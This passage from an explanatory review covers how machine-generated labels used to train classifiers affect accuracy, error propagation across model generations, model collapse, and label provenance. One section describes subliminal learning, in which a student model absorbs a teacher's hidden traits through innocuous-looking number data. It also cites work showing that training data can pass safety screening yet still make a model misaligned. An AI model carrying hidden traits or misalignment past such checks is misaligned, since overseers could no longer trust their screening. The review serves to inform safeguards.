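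Active learning, in which the student picks the items that people label next, barely helped. The researchers started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, testing four ways of choosing them. None reliably beat random choice. Picking the comments with the highest entropy came closest. When people supplied the labels, its score averaged 0.658 over the rounds, against 0.647 for random choice. A language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, so active learning may help more in an unfiltered collection where relevant items are rare.

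### Mixing and weighting labels

A team that has both kinds of label can train on them together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \in \text{human}} H(y_i, q_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{machine}} c_i\, H(m_i, q_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a human label or vote distribution, $m_i$ is a machine one, $c_i$ is the weight for that machine label and $\lambda$ sets the overall influence of the machine labels. With 1,000 human labels, 20,000 machine labels and all weights at 1, machine labels make up 95% of the items in the loss. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.05 gives the two groups equal weight. The team can choose $\lambda$ on a human-labelled development set.

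*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that adding 125 human examples to synthetic ones reliably improved performance in fact-checking and question answering, and that matching the gain from a small human addition could take ten times as many synthetic examples. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found little difference between human and synthetic data up to about 100 examples, after which human data kept improving the student while gains from synthetic data began to stall. In both studies, models wrote the texts as well as the labels, so the gap may be smaller when models only label real texts.

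Choosing which machine labels to replace with human ones is difficult. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa to classify political statements. Accuracy was 83.6% with human labels and 71.5% with labels from Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the highest-entropy machine labels with human labels left accuracy at 71.1%. Replacing the labels that changed when the prompt used different examples raised it to 81.6%. On a hard task, many labels may change in this way, so part of the gain may come from having more human labels.

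Weighting the labels is a gentler alternative. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025), two student models learn a weight for each machine label during training, and correct labels generally ended up with higher weights than wrong ones. Weighting by the model's confidence needs more care with soft labels, because a 50/50 target already trains the student to be unsure. Giving that target a low weight as well would reduce the influence of the ambiguous items the student was meant to learn from. The weight should instead reflect doubt about whether the distribution is right.

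Another option is to keep only labels on which several models agree. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compared 4,930 such labels with 1,616 human ones as training data for a program that finds the relevant accounting rules. Training on the machine labels gave better results on rules absent from training, by up to 16 percentage points, but that is a difference of only four of the 25 such rules, and the confidence intervals overlapped throughout. Keeping only the labels on which models agree also removes most of the items on which a soft label would differ much from a hard one.

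Mixing hard and soft labels from the same teacher can help students that generate text. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that the mix consistently beat soft labels alone, although the student imitated its teacher less closely during training. Their explanation is that some tokens have to be exactly right, because one error ruins everything after it, and hard labels keep the student away from risky alternatives. Mixing may also help coreference programs that read their own earlier links as they move through a document, but the researchers tested only reasoning, coding and open-ended writing.

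The test set needs human labels, whatever mix of labels is used for training. In Pavlovic and colleagues' experiment, the student trained on machine distributions scored 88.0% on the divided images when machine labels counted as correct, against 59.4% for the student trained on vote shares, but it did worse than that student when scored against human labels. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a project that did not let its teacher label the test set for this reason. The teacher had an F1 of 0.517, the best of the candidates, but a student that copied it perfectly would have scored 1.0 on a test set the teacher had labelled.

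## How labelling errors pass into later models

A student model trained on machine labels may label new texts, and another team may train the next model on those labels. Whether an error fades or spreads along this chain depends mostly on whether it is random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher model labels 1,000 pairs of reports that describe different shootings, and wrongly labels 100 of them "same event". If the errors are random, the student model trained on these labels can't predict them, so training pushes its probability of "different event" towards 0.9 on every pair. Its top label is then right for all 1,000 pairs, although its probability for that label is too low. But if the 100 errors are the pairs in which neither report names the victim, the student learns to label such pairs "same event", and more labels from the same teacher reinforce the mistake.

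In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied a simple classifier that learns to choose between two labels from unlimited data, where every training label has the same chance of being wrong. They proved that the classifier ends up matching the best possible one if that chance is below 50%, and learns the exact opposite if it is above 50%. With limited data, random errors cancel out only partly, and a large network can also memorise individual wrong labels.

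A test set labelled by the same teacher model that labelled the training data hides systematic errors, because a student that copies the teacher perfectly gets a perfect score. Such a test set can even make a team choose the worse student. If the teacher consistently links 5% of all pairs wrongly, a student that avoided those errors could score at most 95%.

### A toy model of five generations

Suppose each generation of labels keeps all the errors of the previous one and adds errors to 4% of the labels that were still right. After $t$ generations, the error rate is $1 - 0.96^t$. If people remove half of the inherited errors before each new round, the rate is instead

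$$e_t = \frac{e_{t-1}}{2} + 0.04\left(1 - \frac{e_{t-1}}{2}\right)$$

| Generation | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 7.7% |

With review, the rate levels off at about 7.7%, where people remove as many errors as the next model adds.

Some of the assumptions make the model too pessimistic. One is that the student inherits every error, although random errors partly fade in training. Another is that new errors never cancel old ones, although a second mistake on a yes-or-no question would restore the right answer. A third is that new errors always fall on items that were labelled correctly before. If the same 4% of items were difficult for every model, the error rate would stay at 4%, but those items would be wrong in every generation.

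Other assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation keeps the rate of new errors at 4%, though a model trained on worse labels may make more mistakes. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats all errors as equally easy to spot. Beck and colleagues' workers caught most typing errors but missed most errors that involved the annotation rules. If reviewers always catch half of the new errors in the next round and never catch the other half, the error rate reaches 11.5% after five generations and 20% after ten, and it keeps rising. Human review stops the growth only if people can find every kind of error at least some of the time.

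### Machine labels fed back into training

The most direct evidence on labelling comes from Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). They first trained a model on human labels. In each later round, they added some new items labelled by people and some labelled by the latest model, then retrained on everything collected so far.

One task was to describe photographs of people, including whether the person was male or female. For activities where about 70% of the human labels were "female", the first model, trained only on human labels, answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when machines supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities where most people were male, the models increasingly answered "male". Most of the distortion came from the first round of training, and feedback then pushed it close to the maximum.

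Their image classification task was much more stable. Half of the pictures showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% machine labels and 0.3 points with 50%. Overall accuracy improved over the same period because the training set grew, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how large the bias can get:

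$$\text{bias} \le \frac{m + k}{m}\,\delta$$

Here $m$ is the number of human labels added in each round, $k$ is the number of machine labels, and $\delta$ is the most that one round of training can distort the proportions in its training data. If $\delta$ is two percentage points, the bias can never exceed ten points when people supply 1,000 of every 5,000 new labels, or four points when they supply half. The proof assumes that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does. For the photographs $\delta$ was about 20 points, so the limit was too high to be useful.

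The way a model turns its probabilities into labels also matters. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors, and pictures of health workers who could equally well be either. Suppose the dataset has 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and a model labels 300 more of these ambiguous pictures to add to it. A model that always gives the most likely label will label all 300 as nurses, which raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in proportion to its probabilities keeps the share at about 67%. Training on the probabilities should also preserve the share, but only if they match the proportions in the human labels.

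Replacing bad labels later may not undo all the damage. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), a program used machine labels to decide which features of the data to keep. Over repeated rounds, the labels agreed less with the real ones and the choice of features drifted. Models that used these features did worse even after retraining on real labels.

### Training on generated text

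A larger body of research concerns models trained on text or images generated by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe what they call model collapse. Successive models first lose rare features of the original data, and after more generations their output bears little resemblance to it.

Chance alone can cause the early losses. If a phrase appears in 1% of examples and a model draws 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. A model trained only on those examples can't produce it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

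Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of OPT-125M, a small Meta language model, the first on Wikipedia text and each later one on text written by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity was 34 after training on the original text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of that text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly, though these models also made twice as many passes over their training data.

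Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the worst results come from discarding old data. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The models got worse with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this, because a growing set of purely machine-written stories still made the models worse, though more slowly.

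Even when the original data was kept, the error rose slowly in models that generate pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analysed a simple regression in which each model supplies labels for the next. If new labels replace old ones, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If labels accumulate, the error added in round $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$:

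$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots < 1.65$$

The total error stays below 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds follow. This analysis applies to annotation more directly than the stories do, because in it only the labels come from models. But its errors come from random noise, which later data dilute, whereas a language model that misreads the same kind of report in every round adds the same mistake each time.

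### Which results apply to labels on real text

When a model only labels real texts, unusual articles and dialects stay in the corpus, so the perplexity figures for generated text are weak evidence about annotation.

Rare labels and minority readings can still disappear, and faster than rare phrases do in generated text. If people would split 60/30/10 over three labels and a model stores only the top one, the other two are lost in a single step. Soft labels can prevent this if the model gave the minority readings reasonable probabilities.

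Rationales are generated text about real text, so the research on generated text is more relevant to them than to soft labels. If each new teacher model learns to write rationales from the previous teacher's, unusual but valid arguments may become rarer. The advice to keep the original human data applies in every case.

### Selection by a checker

A team can also have a checker discard bad labels before training. Feng and colleagues worked out how good the checker has to be. Suppose it keeps a share $\phi$ of the correct labels and a share $\psi$ of the wrong ones. In their model, the student learns the right answers if the original error rate is below

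$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

If a checker keeps 90% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones, correct labels will outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps as long as fewer than 75% of the original labels are wrong. This condition is easy to meet if errors are spread evenly.

This condition is much harder to meet when errors are concentrated in one kind of item. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 5% of all pairs but on 90% of the pairs in which neither report names the victim. Even if the checker is as good on those pairs as on the rest, 90% exceeds the 75% threshold. Three in four of the labels that remain for those pairs after checking are wrong, and the student learns the mistake. A project therefore has to measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each difficult kind of item.

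Feng and colleagues tested checkers on the task of estimating a matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how the matrix stretches space. A student model trained on ten million unchecked answers did worse than the model that had produced them. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled.

Llama 3 wrote better news summaries than Llama 2 but was worse at selecting summaries for training. When Llama 3 selected from summaries that Llama 2 had written, models trained on its selection did about as well as models trained on a random one. Models trained on Llama 2's own selection did better. That selection came from a larger set of articles than Llama 2 had trained on, so part of the improvement may come from the extra articles.

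Checking may stop helping after many rounds of retraining. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) reports that a model retrained only on approved data improves at first, then settles on what the checker treats as correct. In one test, a model trained on 500 real images to draw digits improved over 40 rounds until its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000. If the checker is biased, the early gains stall or reverse. In coreference, if a checker approves links between different shootings that sound similar, the retrained model would eventually make the same links.

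### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study, for example, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the levelling off as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare cases seriously, but they think developers can readily avoid the most catastrophic scenarios, which often assume that developers delete all earlier data with each generation.

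The theoretical results also seem to conflict. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that adding real data generally doesn't fully prevent model collapse unless the machine-generated share of the data shrinks towards zero. According to a summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), a machine-generated share of only 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They repeatedly estimate the average and spread of a bell curve from all the data so far, and each new batch mixes real and generated points without telling them apart. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when

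$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1 - \alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the generated share of batch $t$, $n_t$ is the size of the batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the total number of points after adding it. With equal batches, $n_t/N_{t+1}$ is roughly $1/t$. Any fixed share of real data then gives a multiple of $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit, so even 1% of real data is enough in the end.

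Recovery can be very slow, though, when most of each batch is generated. If less than half is generated, halving the squared error of the average requires about doubling the total number of rounds, just as it would with real data alone. In this model, the total must grow about fourfold when 75% is generated and 32-fold when 90% is.

The two results rest on different assumptions about the machine's errors. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the generator is refitted every round to data that include fresh real points, so its errors gradually shrink. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the machine-made data differ persistently from the real data. This is closer to a project whose language model consistently mislabels one kind of text, so Turgeman and Tirer's more hopeful theorem offers little reassurance about systematic errors.

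*Dream machine* (2026) describes the published evidence of collapse in recent commercial models as mixed, and notes that most companies haven't said how much machine-made text they filter out of their training data.

### What label checks can miss

A student model can learn more from a teacher model than the labels appear to contain. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. In one example, they told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", even though the numbers never mentioned cats.

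Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their starting points were independent. Their explanation is that when the two share initial weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees that a shared starting point is necessary, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the effect.

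Newer experiments cast doubt on that condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that didn't share initial weights, training texts, size or architecture. It also finds that, contrary to the earlier paper's title, the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Using a different base model therefore lowers the risk but may not remove it.

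It is unclear how much this matters for annotation, because a category label can carry far less hidden information than a long sequence of numbers. Rationales and a teacher's internal encodings can carry more. More generally, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

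Using related models as teacher and judge causes a different problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that models acting as judges favour students trained on data from a related model. The bias was stronger for smaller students and hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. Annotation projects often train small students for subjective tasks, so they are particularly exposed to this bias. If one model labels the training data and a related model grades the student, a high grade may mostly reflect the relationship between the two models.

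### Machine answers in human data

Human labels protect against these problems only if people actually made them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts. They estimated, from keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text, that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to short labels.

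More recent measurements vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), which surveyed 250 participants in total, found that the frequency of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on the recruitment site Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Steps such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

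The largest direct measurement is much more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time.

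The 1% figure could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so the rate for coreference annotation may be higher than average.

If five people vote on each item and each vote has an independent 1% chance of coming from a chatbot, about one item in 1,000 has two or more chatbot votes. At 40%, about two-thirds of items do, and the vote shares used as soft labels partly measure how often a chatbot repeats the same answer.

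The machine votes wouldn't be spread evenly. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. One such worker on a team of six annotators could affect a large part of a corpus. Existing checks would probably not catch them, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that were known to have broken an explicit ban and had a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't cover. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across studies as well as checking individual answers.

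### Safeguards

Teams should record where every label came from at the time of labelling, because reliably detecting machine-made content afterwards is still an unsolved problem. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers watermarked the company's machine translations so that they could avoid training on them, but a single category label is too short to carry a watermark. A useful record of a label's origin, or provenance, includes:

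- the person or the exact model version that supplied the label
- the versions of the prompt and the codebook
- whether the person had seen a machine suggestion
- any later correction, with the original label kept
- the models that have trained on the label.

If the team later finds that one prompt produced false links, it can trace all the affected labels and retrain the models that used them.

A project also needs a set of labels that people made without machine suggestions. The team should reserve part of this set for testing and keep that part out of training and prompt writing. The rest should go into the training data for every model generation, in line with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results. If crowd workers supply the labels, the team should first check whether they used chatbots.

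A fixed core goes out of date as topics and language change, so people should label a fresh random sample in each round. By Taori and Hashimoto's formula, raising the human share of new labels from 20% to 50% cuts the maximum bias by 60% if $\delta$ stays the same. A project that adds 5,000 labels per round would then need 2,500 human labels instead of 1,000, which it may be unable to afford. Auditing a smaller sample with the methods described earlier can still show whether errors are growing.

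The simplest protection is often to go back to the original texts and label them with a tested model, instead of training each student on the previous student's labels. In the toy model, this keeps the error rate at 4%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) offers some support from mathematics. When a model trained on labels that it kept updating itself, training increasingly rewarded agreement among its answers, even when they were wrong. Labels from a fixed earlier version of the model kept training stable and gave about the same performance.

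The labeller and checker should come from different model families to reduce the risk of preference leakage. Their errors may still be correlated, as they were in Li and colleagues' panel of models. The team should test the checker on human-labelled items before relying on it, and look at what it rejects. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that selecting data by quality scores, such as a model's confidence, can speed up the loss of variety. In annotation, a confidence filter would tend to remove rare categories and minority readings first.
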